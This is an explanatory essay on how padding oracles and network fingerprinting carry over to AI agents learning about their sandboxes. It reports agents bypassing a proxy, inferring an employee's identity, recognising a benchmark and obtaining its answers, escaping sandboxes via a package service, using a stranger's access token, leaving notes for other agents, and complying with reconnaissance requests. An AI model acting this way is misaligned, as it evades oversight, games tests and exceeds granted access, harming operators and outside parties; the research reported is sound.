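### What TLS 1.3 removed

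TLS 1.3, specified in *RFC 8446* (Rescorla, 2018), removed the vulnerable methods instead of repairing them again. Browsers no longer send a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key, which is the message Bleichenbacher's attack depends on. TLS 1.3 also allows only authenticated encryption, in which decryption includes a check for tampering. An altered message fails that check before the receiver interprets its contents, so there is no separate padding error to detect. Black and Urtubia (2002), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, had already argued for authenticated encryption in response to Vaudenay's attack.

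Many servers still support older versions of TLS, and some remained vulnerable. In a survey published in 2019, Merget and colleagues found padding oracles on 1.83% of the top million websites and identified 93 different patterns of vulnerable behaviour. An attacker could detect some of these patterns without precise timing. For example, some servers closed the connection normally after one kind of padding error and abruptly after another, which an eavesdropper can see even if the error messages are encrypted.

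By June 2025, about 75% of the most popular websites supported TLS 1.3, but all of them still supported TLS 1.2, according to figures from the security company Qualys reported by SSL Insights. TLS 1.2 can also use authenticated encryption and avoid the old RSA method, so these sites are not necessarily all vulnerable. In the draft standard *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2*, Bartle and Aviram (2024) proposed ending the use of the RSA method. Until server owners disable it everywhere, upgrading one server may not be enough, because an attacker may be able to use a vulnerable older server against connections to a modern one that shares its RSA key.

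Researchers have also found subtler ways to revive the 1998 attack. Böck, Somorovsky and Young list later work in *The ROBOT Attack*, including a 2019 attack that uses traces left in a processor's cache and the 2023 Marvin attack, which uses timing.

### Four conditions for an oracle

These attacks all work only if the attacker can choose inputs, tell the replies apart and make many attempts against a secret that stays the same.

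The attacker's inputs have to affect how the system processes the secret. Bleichenbacher and Vaudenay could both alter an intercepted message in ways that predictably changed the decrypted text. Authenticated encryption prevents this because the receiver rejects every altered message.

TLS developers put most of their effort into making the replies indistinguishable, which turned out to be very difficult. They had to eliminate differences in the wording and number of errors, the state of the connection and the response time. Some of these differences depend on parts of the system that they don't control.

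The number of attempts needed ranges from about a thousand for a block of WTLS traffic to more than eight million sessions for Lucky Thirteen. Ending the session after an error means each attempt requires more work, but this gives limited protection if the victim's software reconnects automatically.

The secret also has to stay the same between attempts. Canvel and colleagues could combine what they learned over many sessions because the email program always sent the same password.

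### How far the comparison applies to agents

These attacks all targeted encryption, but the same conditions help show how much an AI agent could learn about the infrastructure behind its tools.

An agent can usually choose the file names, addresses and search terms in its tool calls. The harness or the tool may reject some of them before they reach the system behind the tool, and the error then reveals only what the tool accepts.

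Tool errors are also much easier to distinguish than a TLS server's replies, because they are often specific by design. An agent can read in the text what an attacker on TLS had to infer from millisecond differences in response time. Response times may be less useful to an agent, because it may not see how long a call took unless the harness reports it or the agent can run code to measure it.

The number of attempts is more of a constraint. A failed tool call doesn't normally end the task, so in this respect tools are more like WTLS than TLS. But an agent that makes 300 calls could recover only two or three bytes with Vaudenay's method, and Bleichenbacher's would need far more calls. An agent that can run its own code may be able to send thousands of requests in a single tool call, so limiting tool calls doesn't necessarily limit attempts. A limit on requests, enforced by the service that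 receives them, would be more reliable.

Infrastructure is often stable. A company's network layout or database version may stay the same for months, while TLS session keys change with every connection. The sandbox may be less stable. If the operator builds a new one for each task, details such as temporary file names may be useless next time, even though the network outside hasn't changed.

The comparison is also weaker because Vaudenay's attacker can confirm one byte at a time, while a file service that returns "not found" for every wrong name doesn't show whether a guess was nearly right. Some systems do reveal information in stages, for example when an error shows whether a folder is missing or only the file inside it. Knowledge of common file names also helps a language model guess, much as a dictionary helped in Canvel's attack.

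An agent is also less certain what a reply means. An encryption standard defines exactly which padding is valid, so an attacker can draw a precise conclusion from each success. A tool timeout has several possible causes, and repeating the call may not show which one applies. Bleichenbacher's attacker can also check the final answer by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the intercepted message. An agent that infers a firewall exists often has no comparable test.

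The traditional repair would also do more harm to agents. Working browsers almost never send badly padded messages, so their users lose very little if the server gives the same uninformative error for every decryption failure. Agents regularly make honest mistakes, and uninformative errors would leave out the details they need to correct those mistakes.

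## How do errors and silences identify software and networks?

Identifying a program takes much less information than decrypting a message, because an attacker only has to choose among the programs that exist rather than recover every byte. Ten bits would be enough to distinguish 1,000 equally common candidates. Identification also doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Standards leave many details of error handling to the programmer, so two programs can both follow a standard correctly and still fail in different ways.

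### Refusals, "unreachable" messages and silence

Programs on a networked computer accept connections on numbered ports. If someone tries to connect to a port where no program is listening, the computer normally refuses by sending back a reset. The reset shows that the request got through and that something at that address is working, although a firewall can also send one on another machine's behalf.

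When the network can't deliver a request, the destination or a router on the way there may send back an "unreachable" message. Its source address often shows which one sent it. The message also includes a code for the reason, which can distinguish a fault, such as a missing route to the machine, from a block set by an administrator. Anyone who receives the code for a block knows that a filter exists and has some idea where it is.

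Silence supports the weakest conclusions because it has so many possible causes. *Remote OS detection via TCP/IP Stack FingerPrinting* (Fyodor, 1998) describes how the network scanner Nmap allowed for this. Nearly every operating system replied to most of Nmap's test messages, so Fyodor treated a missing reply as evidence about the network and didn't count it against a match, except in two tests that some operating systems ignore.

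A limit on error messages can also cause silence. Linux at the time sent at most 80 "unreachable" messages every four seconds, so someone who tested ports quickly would stop getting replies even though the later ports were no different. Fyodor pointed out that the limit could help identify Linux, but he left that test out of Nmap's system detection because it would be slow and lost messages would make the count inaccurate.

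### How operating systems differ

Nmap identified operating systems by sending them unusual messages and comparing the replies with a file of known patterns. One test sent a message to close a connection that had never been opened. The TCP standard required the machine to ignore it, but Windows, Cisco's systems and several versions of Unix replied with a reset. A reset therefore showed that the machine didn't follow the standard, which narrowed the possible operating systems to a short list.

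Error messages were especially useful. An "unreachable" message has to quote the start of the message that caused it, and most systems quoted only the required minimum. Solaris quoted slightly more and Linux more still, so Nmap could recognise both even on a machine with no open ports. Other systems quoted a version they had altered during processing. AIX and BSDI, for example, returned a length 20 bytes too high. Nmap ran nine tests on these error messages alone.

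Few of the tests could identify a system alone, but together they were precise. Nmap could tell Solaris from one version of Linux that supported the same optional features with the same values, because the two systems listed those features in a different order. It could also distinguish Solaris 2.5 from 2.6, and Linux kernel 2.0.30 from 2.0.31. It couldn't tell Windows 95, 98 and NT apart, because Microsoft had apparently used the same networking code in all three.

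Attackers want to know which software a machine runs because many security flaws affect only certain versions. Fyodor described how someone could scan 500,000 machines, keep the results, and search them the day a new flaw became public. He also imagined a caller who pretends to be from the manufacturer's support department and gains the company's trust by knowing exactly which model it uses. In both cases, the probing may end long before the harm occurs.

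### Error pages, stack traces and suggested names

Often no inference is necessary because systems display what they run. In 1998, a machine at a Japanese university showed anyone who connected a banner listing its operating system, version and hardware model. Fyodor complained that manufacturers still shipped systems with such banners and that many administrators never turned them off. But a banner is only text, so an administrator can easily falsify it.

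Default error pages are harder to clean up because administrators may not know they exist. A web server's built-in "not found" page has its own wording and layout, so it can identify the product even after the administrator has removed the version number. A stack trace reveals more because it lists the functions that were running when a program failed, usually with file paths and line numbers, and often with library names. The line numbers can indicate the version, because functions move within a file as developers edit the code.

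Applications can also reveal whether something exists. The login page that distinguishes unknown usernames from wrong passwords does this, and so can cloud storage. Customers of Amazon's S3 service have traditionally shared a single pool of names for their storage areas, called buckets. A request for an unused name returns a different error from a request for a private bucket, so a stranger can try likely names, such as a company's name followed by "backup", and find out which are in use. The error doesn't show who owns the bucket, and someone other than the company may have taken the name first.

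Some interfaces correct a wrong guess. GraphQL is a query language in which a program asks a server for named fields, such as a customer's address. Widely used GraphQL software responds to a misspelled field name by suggesting real names that resemble it. If developers turn off the feature that lists every field but leave these suggestions on, someone can still recover part of the list by trying ordinary words. The same suggestions help an honest agent avoid several failed calls after a typing error.

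### Learning the states of a TLS server

A server's responses to a sequence of messages can be much more distinctive than any one reply. *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (de Ruiter and Poll, 2015) tested nine TLS implementations, some in several versions. The test software sent each server TLS messages in many different orders, including orders that make no sense in a real connection. It recorded whether the server replied normally, sent an error, closed the connection or stayed silent until a time limit. LearnLib, which uses a modified form of Angluin's algorithm, then inferred a model of the server's states from these records.

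All nine implementations produced different models, so de Ruiter and Poll concluded that someone could use a model to identify the software on a remote server. The models had between six and 16 states. Many of the differences were in the error messages, which the TLS specifications largely leave to the developer. The models also differed between four successive versions of OpenSSL, which had 16, 11, 10 and 7 states.

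Unexpected states sometimes led to security flaws, and the study found new ones in three of the nine implementations:

- At the end of a TLS handshake, the two sides compare a summary of all the messages so far to check that nobody has tampered with them. In GnuTLS, a certain message sent during the handshake erased the record used for this summary, so the check no longer covered the earlier messages.
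- Java's implementation let a client skip the message that turns on encryption. The server then encrypted its own data but accepted unencrypted data from the client.
- OpenSSL accepted an extra message after the handshake and from then on used the same keys in both directions.

The developers fixed all three. The same irregularities had made the software easier to identify. De Ruiter and Poll argued that a security protocol should have no unnecessary behaviour, even if no one can see how to exploit it.

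Their results also show that error messages can be misleading if taken literally. RSA BSAFE for C, a commercial library, replied to certain messages with an error meaning that an integrity check had failed. Its replies to other messages at the same point suggested that it could decrypt and check them correctly. An engineer who believed the error would have looked for a problem with the keys. Another implementation, miTLS, was so slow that some replies arrived after the time limit and looked like answers to the next message. The researchers had to lengthen the limit to make sense of its behaviour.

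These tests ran under controlled conditions, where the researchers could adjust and restart the software. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tried the method on live websites. Of the 7,337 domains they took from programmes that invite security testing, 5,851 supported TLS on the usual port. Learning finished for 1,285 of these, or 22%. Another 173 blocked the connections, and most of the rest exceeded the time limits of 24 hours for the first set of messages and 72 hours for the second.

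The main obstacle was inconsistent replies. A large website may have many servers behind one address, and if they run different software or settings, the reply to the same sequence of messages depends on which server receives it. Network delays have a similar effect. When a repeated sequence got a new answer, the program tried it seven more times and kept the most common answer. This works for an occasional late reply but is much less useful if two different servers share the traffic equally.

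The number of connections also affects how long the learning takes. In a trial on OpenSSL, learning with the smallest set of messages took 140,707 connections using an ordinary cache of earlier replies. The researchers cut this to 2,447, mainly by skipping messages that couldn't reveal anything new. They paused for at least 1.5 seconds after each connection to avoid disrupting the websites. At that rate, the pauses alone would take more than two days for 140,707 connections and about an hour for 2,447.

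Maehren and colleagues compared their models and found that many websites behaved very much like a recent version of OpenSSL, while few resembled a version from 2015. They left for future work whether matching such models to known libraries can reliably identify the library a website uses. The unique fingerprints from 2015 are therefore good evidence that implementations differ, but weaker evidence that an outsider can identify the software on an arbitrary website.

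### Locating machines in a cloud

Cloud customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical hardware, and the provider decides where each one runs. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues investigated how much of this hidden placement an ordinary customer of Amazon's EC2 service could work out.

They began by launching 20 virtual machines for each of 15 combinations of location and machine type, and recorded their internal network addresses. The three locations used separate address ranges, and machines of the same type tended to have nearby addresses. After launching 4,499 machines in all, they mapped 869 blocks of addresses. They assigned a single location and type to 723 blocks, and a location with two possible types to another 23. They had too little data to label the remaining 123. The map let them estimate the location and type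 of a stranger's server from its address.

The researchers also needed to know when two virtual machines were on the same physical computer. On EC2, traffic to and from a virtual machine passed through a management system on its host, so two machines with the same management address were probably neighbours. The researchers checked this with pairs of their own machines by having one use the disk heavily and seeing whether the other's disk slowed down. They sent 62 short messages this way between supposed neighbours; 60 arrived intact and the other two had one wrong bit each.

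In the last step, the researchers tried to get a virtual machine onto the same physical computer as a chosen target. They launched the target themselves, then launched 20 more virtual machines from a different account within about five minutes. In 12 of 30 trials, at least one of the 20 landed on the target's computer. Sharing a computer doesn't by itself expose the target's data, but it may let an attacker use side channels such as the processor's cache.

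Ristenpart and colleagues suggested that providers could assign internal addresses at random, separate customers' networks and stop the management system from answering route queries. They expected these measures to slow attackers but not stop them, and thought letting customers decide who may share their hardware would be better.

Providers introduced private networks for each customer. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, published in 2015, found that these networks had made address mapping ineffective. Customers still shared machines, however, and the study found new ways to detect neighbours on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Attempts to share a machine with a target succeeded ten times as often as they would have under a secure placement policy, and cost up to $114 less. *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud* (Xu, Wang and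 Wu, 2015) likewise found a new way to reach a target's computer from inside Amazon's private networks.

Serverless platforms hide more of their infrastructure. A customer supplies a small program, called a function, and the provider runs it on demand on a machine the customer never manages. For the 2018 paper *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Serverless Platforms*, Wang, Li and colleagues launched more than 50,000 copies of functions on the platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most of their evidence came from system files and settings that a function could read. An agent running code in a sandbox can also read similar material.

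On Amazon's platform, one of these files contained an identifier for the virtual machine underneath. The researchers confirmed its meaning by writing a known amount of data in one function and watching the disk statistics visible to another. The identifier showed that Amazon packed functions tightly, with up to 3,328 megabytes of memory allotted on each machine, and never put two customers on the same one. On Microsoft's platform, customers did share machines. When the researchers ran 500 functions from each of two accounts, 30% of the copies shared a virtual machine with the other account. Google filtered or disabled much of this information, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell its machines apart.

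When Wang and colleagues repeated the test in May 2018, Microsoft's customers no longer shared virtual machines. The researchers recommended that platforms restrict access to system information and provide what customers need through official requests, which the platform can log and check for suspicious patterns.

### Language-model services

When a company doesn't disclose which language model its chatbot uses, errors may still narrow the possibilities, because providers have their own error codes, usage limits and maximum input lengths. If the company passes a provider's error on to the user unchanged, the text may name the provider.

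The model's ordinary answers are also evidence of which model it is. Models differ in how they refuse requests and in which words they favour, so an observer can put the same questions to the unknown service and to several known models and compare the answers. The observer usually needs many replies, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The company's hidden instructions may also change the model's style, and some services send easy and difficult questions to different models.

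Asking the model for its name, like reading a banner, can give the wrong answer. The company may have instructed it to use another name, or it may have learned a competitor's name from its training data.

### Wrong identifications

A fingerprint can correctly identify a device in front of a server rather than the server itself. Maehren and colleagues found 11 domains with a flaw in the tampering check and traced it to Citrix NetScaler, a product that companies put in front of their web servers. The flaw reveals little about the servers behind it. On 17 other domains, the replies suggested that a filter was examining the traffic before it reached the TLS software. Someone who didn't notice the filter might mistake its behaviour for the server's.

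Shared platforms make it hard to tell where one system ends and another begins. Maehren and colleagues reported complete or partial models for 1,304 domains, but these had only 835 addresses between them, so counting domains overstates the number of independent systems. An earlier study of Amazon's serverless platform made the opposite error by assuming that functions reporting the same start-up time were on the same virtual machine. Wang and colleagues checked this method against their own and found that it merged 940 machines into 600, mislabelling 36% of them. They judged most of the conclusions that the earlier study drew from this method to be inaccurate.

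Two systems may also look alike by chance or because someone has disguised one of them. One of Nmap's tests used a number that controls how much data a machine will accept at once, and the new value Microsoft chose for the successor to Windows NT 4 was the one OpenBSD and FreeBSD already used. An administrator can copy another product's banner or error page in minutes, but imitating its response to every unusual sequence of messages is much harder. Identifications that combine many tests are therefore more trustworthy.

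Updates make old fingerprints unreliable. An observer who knew OpenSSL only by its 16-state model wouldn't have recognised the seven-state version. Performance can change even faster. In less than a year, the time to start a new function roughly quadrupled on Google's platform and fell to about a fifteenth on Microsoft's. Anyone using start-up times to tell the platforms apart would have had to measure them again.

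When software is rare, even an accurate test for it can produce mostly false positives. Suppose one server in 1,000 runs a product, and a test recognises 99% of those servers but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 servers, the test finds 99 of the 100 that run the product and wrongly flags 999 that don't, so only 9% of the positive results are correct. A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's, but two tests that examine the same proxy will make the same mistake.

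The cloud researchers could check their inferences because they controlled both machines they were comparing. Someone probing a stranger's network usually controls only one end of the connection and has to decide how far to trust an unconfirmed identification.

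## What can an AI agent learn about the sandbox it runs in?

An agent in a sandbox has an advantage over someone fingerprinting a server over the internet because it is already inside. It can read the machine's files and settings, see open network connections and call whatever services the operator provides. Researchers who studied serverless platforms in 2018 gathered most of their evidence this way, but they had to interpret the files themselves. An agent can both read and interpret them, so it may learn a lot about its sandbox before anything fails.

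### The OpenClaw experiment

*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a computer directly. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a copy of OpenClaw on its own research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why the institute had deployed it. The agent could reach outside networks only through internal proxies, programs that relayed its requests to language models.

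The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and in TLS certificates. A server presents a certificate to prove its identity, so the certificate normally has to include the server's domain name.

The agent also inferred the full name of an AISI employee from a username in the container's DNS settings, which tell a machine how to look up network addresses. According to Pignati (2026), *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, an article for the security company NeuralTrust, the platform labelled each workspace with a name derived from its owner's username, and the label appeared in those settings.

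Hardware identifiers and system version strings revealed the cloud provider and the type of machine. The agent's configuration files contained internal proxy addresses and encoded references to credentials. The agent used these to work out how AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models. Pignati adds that the credentials were short-lived and gave only narrow access.

The agent learned what its evaluators at AISI were researching from a single request for the list of available models. The reply listed more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Their names were descriptive enough for the agent to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research themes, which AISI confirmed was accurate. According to Pignati, the early models were for work on ciphers and hidden messages, and later ones were for studying whether models recognise tests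 or deliberately underperform on them.

The agent found all this information inside the sandbox, without breaking out or exploiting a software flaw. But the information can still cause harm outside, because many of AISI's evaluations let agents use websites, code repositories and other services that AISI doesn't control. An agent that has learned an employee's name could include it in a request to one of these services, either by following instructions planted in a web page or through its own reasoning.

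The agent was told to investigate, so the experiment is evidence of what an agent can find, but not of how often agents look without being told to.

### Three rounds of hardening

After each round of prompting, AISI tried to remove the sources the agent had used. Pignati describes these changes more fully, but second-hand.

AISI first changed the configuration files and network settings so that the agent saw only dummy keys, dummy addresses and generic DNS entries. A new proxy next to the agent added the real credentials to each outgoing request.

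The agent then bypassed the proxy. The operating system's record of open connections included the network addresses of the services behind the proxy, so the agent connected to them directly and read their certificates, which again contained AISI's domain name. In response, AISI added firewall rules that let the agent connect only to programs on its own machine, so all other traffic had to pass through the proxy.

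The agent could still request the list of models through the proxy. AISI stopped this by allowing only requests that generate text.

AISI's name survived the first fix because it was stored in several places. Removing one copy of a fact doesn't help if an agent can still reach another, so a defender has to find every copy, including those in records kept for unrelated reasons. Pignati doesn't report any way around the final restrictions, but this may only be because the experiment ended there.

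Defenders can also use this ability. In July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

### How much came from failures

The agent made most of its findings by reading metadata, which revealed the cloud provider, the employee's name, how AISI routes its requests and, at first, AISI's own name. Successful calls returned the list of models and the certificates that revealed AISI's name again after the first fix.

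Neither AISI nor Pignati attributes any of the findings to an error message, a timeout or a refusal, so failures seem to have contributed very little.

Failures may have helped the agent indirectly. Once the proxy hid the internal addresses, failing to find them in the old place could have led the agent to look elsewhere. But the researchers also prompted it again in each round, so it may have kept looking because they told it to.

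Successful calls were more useful than failed ones. A single request for available models returned more than a thousand names. Learning them from yes-or-no replies would have taken at least one call per name. After AISI's last fix, the same request returned only a rejection, which doesn't reveal the names.

Failures would matter more in a sandbox where the agent could read less. The OpenClaw experiment can't show how much an agent could learn from failures alone, because its agent had better evidence from the start.

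### When an empty sandbox is a clue

The agent also concluded that it was in an evaluation. According to AISI, the agent inferred this from the nature of its deployment and from what it already knew about AISI's work. That knowledge probably helped a lot, because AISI is known for testing AI systems, and an agent that finds AISI's name on its machine has good reason to suspect a test. The name of a bank or a hospital would have been much weaker evidence.

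Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. AISI is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to appear less capable.

AISI warns that removing everything that might identify a sandbox may not stop an agent from recognizing it, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test. An ordinary work machine usually has old files, half-finished projects and signs of other users.

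Some made-up numbers show how strong this clue could be. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that one in ten of its sessions is a test. If half of all tests use an almost empty machine, but only 5% of ordinary jobs do, then the probability of a test, given an empty machine, is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

The clue depends entirely on the difference between the two rates. If operators started most ordinary jobs on equally bare machines, the agent would learn nothing from an empty sandbox, and its estimate would stay at 10%. An evaluator has little control over how other people run their agents, but can make the test environment look more like an ordinary one.

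Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to test whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. When they checked their simulated setting, none of the models they tested could reliably tell its records apart from those of real deployments. This is encouraging, but a model may find it easier to recognise a test from inside, where it can open more files or try another connection to check its suspicion.

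If evaluators copy realistic contents from a real workplace, they give the agent access to more private information. If they invent the contents, they have to keep hundreds of details consistent, because a project history in which every file has the same date would also look suspicious.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, failures led Claude Opus 4.6 to guess that it was taking a test and work out which one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 problems that test how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic ran it in a setup where several agents shared the work, and the model identified the test on two of the problems.

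The model began with ordinary searches. In one case, it processed about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) across dozens of platforms and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it analyzed the question itself, which was so specific that it looked artificial.

The model considered several explanations, including that the question came from GAIA, another benchmark for AI agents, or that it had no answer and was meant to test whether a model would admit defeat. The model checked 122 GAIA questions, ruled that benchmark out, worked through others and eventually identified BrowseComp. It then obtained the benchmark's answers. It confirmed one answer with a normal web search before submitting it, and submitted the other directly.

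Each failed search revealed little about where the answer was, like checking one folder out of 1,024. Together, the failures were better evidence that the question came from a search benchmark, because benchmark designers deliberately choose facts that are hard to find, while people mostly ask about things that turn up somewhere. But no number of failed searches could have shown which benchmark it was. The model relied on its knowledge of existing benchmarks and on public pages it read successfully to work that out. Its first guess was wrong, and it discovered the mistake only because it could check.

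The inference was also about the task's purpose. An agent can learn something about the question and the web from a search that finds nothing, but very little about the machine that ran the search. BrowseComp is therefore a good example of how repeated failure can change an agent's beliefs, but not of an agent discovering hidden infrastructure.

The two problems make up only about 0.16% of the benchmark. On 16 others, the model tried the same strategy but ran into technical obstacles, such as files in the wrong format or pages that required a login. In four cases, the model abandoned the original search entirely to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

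Even long, fruitless searches probably don't often lead the model to look for the benchmark. After corrections, the multi-agent setup scored 86.57%, so it got about 170 problems wrong, but Anthropic found only 18 runs in which the model went looking for the benchmark. That count includes only visible attempts, and the model may have suspected a test in other runs without mentioning it or acting on it.

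The Decoder also reports that the rate of such cases was 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one. These figures appear to cover a broader group of cases. The change notes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 list 11 problems that the multi-agent setup solved in unintended ways and three that a new check found in the single-agent setup. Dividing these counts by 1,266 gives the same two percentages. Some of the 11 may therefore be cases in which the model came across a leaked answer without suspecting it was being tested. The difference between the two setups is also based on very few cases.

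Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight of them, so the multi-agent score fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

Anthropic didn't classify the behaviour as a security problem because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search. But it acknowledged that the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a long and difficult task.

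The model saw both the failed searches and the strange question, so we can't tell from this case how much each affected it. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same question after different numbers of failed searches and recording when it first mentions a benchmark. They could then repeat the test with more natural-sounding questions.

Models can also recognise tests without a long series of failures. The Decoder cites a study of how well models tell tests from real tasks, by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains AI safety researchers, and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 in scenarios where a model acts as an agent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came close. All three are older than the model in the BrowseComp case. The contrast with Souly and colleagues' results suggests that a model's ability to recognise a test depends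 a lot on how realistic the test is.

### Attackers who ask an agent to explore

AISI's researchers asked an agent to investigate its own sandbox, and an attacker who can send instructions to someone else's agent can ask it to do the same. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) tested how often agents comply with such requests. The study compared OpenClaw with five commercial products based on it, using 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the stages of an attack.

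Two of the categories involve gathering information. In the 14 reconnaissance cases, the agent must collect information for planning an attack, such as a target's domain names and network details. In the 29 discovery cases, it must explore the system and internal network around it. For comparison, the table also shows results for data theft, in which the agent must send information out, and for all the tests combined.

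| Product | Reconnaissance | Discovery | Data theft | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (with GPT-5.4 mini) | 71% | 55% | 0% | 19% |
| KimiClaw | 100% | 69% | 0% | 41% |
| ArkClaw | 50% | 76% | 13% | 30% |
| QClaw | 100% | 83% | 80% | 55% |
| AutoClaw | 93% | 76% | 13% | 50% |
| MaxClaw | 50% | 48% | 0% | 16% |

On average, 77% of the reconnaissance attempts and 68% of the discovery attempts succeeded, compared with 35% of all attempts. Each product had only 14 reconnaissance tests, so one result changes its rate by seven percentage points.

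Wang and colleagues attribute the high rates to the similarity between reconnaissance and ordinary troubleshooting. An engineer who wants to know why a program can't reach its database might ask an agent to check the network settings, list the running programs and see which ports are open. An attacker who wants a map of the network might ask for the same things. When running Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw was more likely to carry out an attacker's request if it looked like debugging, diagnosis or a permissions check. A failure, whether real or invented, therefore gives an attacker a good excuse to explore.

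In one of the successful tests, OpenClaw read the same kind of network settings that revealed the AISI employee's name. The attacker doesn't need to know how to interpret the results, because the agent can do that too.

Many of these requests would be harmless if they came from the machine's owner, so a high success rate here isn't always a defect in the agent. An agent that refused to look at network settings would be of little use for fixing a broken connection. The text of a request often doesn't show who wrote it or why.

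KimiClaw's website tries to stop some dangerous requests by blocking messages that contain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's list of user accounts. When it blocks a message, the site shows "Message sending failed", which looks like a fault rather than a denial, so an honest user might waste time checking the connection. The filter did little against reconnaissance, because those requests can use ordinary technical language. All 14 reconnaissance attempts on KimiClaw succeeded.

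Wang and colleagues argue that gathering information makes the later stages of an attack easier. This is plausible, but success rates for separate categories can't establish it. KimiClaw had a rate of 100% for reconnaissance and 0% for data theft, so an agent that readily describes its surroundings may still refuse to send data out or be unable to.

The choice of model mattered less for information gathering than for more openly suspicious requests. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini carried out 10 of the 14 reconnaissance requests and 16 of the 29 discovery requests, while Kimi K2.5 carried out 12 and 14, respectively. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 requests to obtain passwords and other credentials, while Kimi K2.5 carried out four of them.

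KimiClaw and OpenClaw were both tested with the Kimi K2.5 model, but KimiClaw's success rate for moving from one machine to others on the network was 67%, compared with 8% for OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around KimiClaw's model, which gives the agent more scope to chain tools together and keep a long task going.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a later evaluation of five models on three platforms, also found that the software's effect depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time in the worst case but 22% of the time on SeClaw, a hardened version of OpenClaw that is more secure partly because it leaves out features. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was near 22% on every platform, so hardening made almost no difference.

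## Do failing tools lead agents to probe the systems around them?

In the OpenClaw studies, agents explored because somebody told them to. Other agents have explored without being told to, and in several well-documented cases they did so after finding that something they needed was broken or out of reach. These cases don't establish that the failures caused the probing, because most of the evidence comes from investigations after the fact, and the agents that met the most failures also had the hardest tasks and often a lot of time.

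### The o1-preview case

OpenAI (2024) described an early example in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 models. Testers gave a version of o1-preview a hacking exercise: break into a program on another machine and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves success. The other machine never started because of a bug in the test system.

The model couldn't connect and suspected a fault in the network's address lookup. It scanned the network for the missing machine and instead found a management service that a misconfiguration had left open. The model used this service to list the machines on the host computer, identified the broken one and briefly tried to work out why it hadn't started. When it couldn't repair the machine, it started a modified copy that revealed the flag.

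Most of these steps are ordinary troubleshooting, and it isn't obvious when the model stopped diagnosing the fault and started looking for a shortcut. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration it expects from its models, but also saw elements of power seeking, because the model responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more resources. The test system stayed secure because OpenAI hadn't relied on the boundary that the model crossed.

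The model didn't need to be a skilled hacker to do this. In OpenAI's tests, o1-preview solved none of the college-level hacking challenges, even with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI also noted that the o1 models sometimes failed to change strategy when their first one didn't work, so failure didn't reliably make them look elsewhere. The case shows that a broken test can lead to probing, but it is a single attempt that OpenAI chose to describe because it was unusual.

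### Blocked tasks in May 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months earlier, agents in training that couldn't complete ordinary tasks had begun misusing the internal service involved in the incident, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August.

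On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. Its sandbox blocked internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution, then tried to get outside access through one of its few tools, a shared service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

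On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on the package service asking for it. The next day, another agent in that experiment needed the same file. It had internet access, but several kinds of search found nothing. It guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using someone else's publicly exposed access token.

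Other agents soon found the notes and added their own, which turned the package service into a message board. They did this with credentials OpenAI had given them and didn't need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, however, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

These cases matter because the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. An agent told to break into software is already looking for weaknesses, but one told to complete a spreadsheet normally isn't. In each case the agent also had a specific reason to look further, because it knew which file it was missing.

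The misuse may not have begun with the blocked tasks. OpenAI's timeline records that an agent wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, 18 days before the spreadsheet task, but gives no reason. That agent may also have had a blocked task, or it may have been testing the service while everything worked.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

The July incident took place during ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can use a specified flaw in software to retrieve a flag. In late June, agents taking this test had gained administrator control of the package service. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Rebuilding the service erased the message board.

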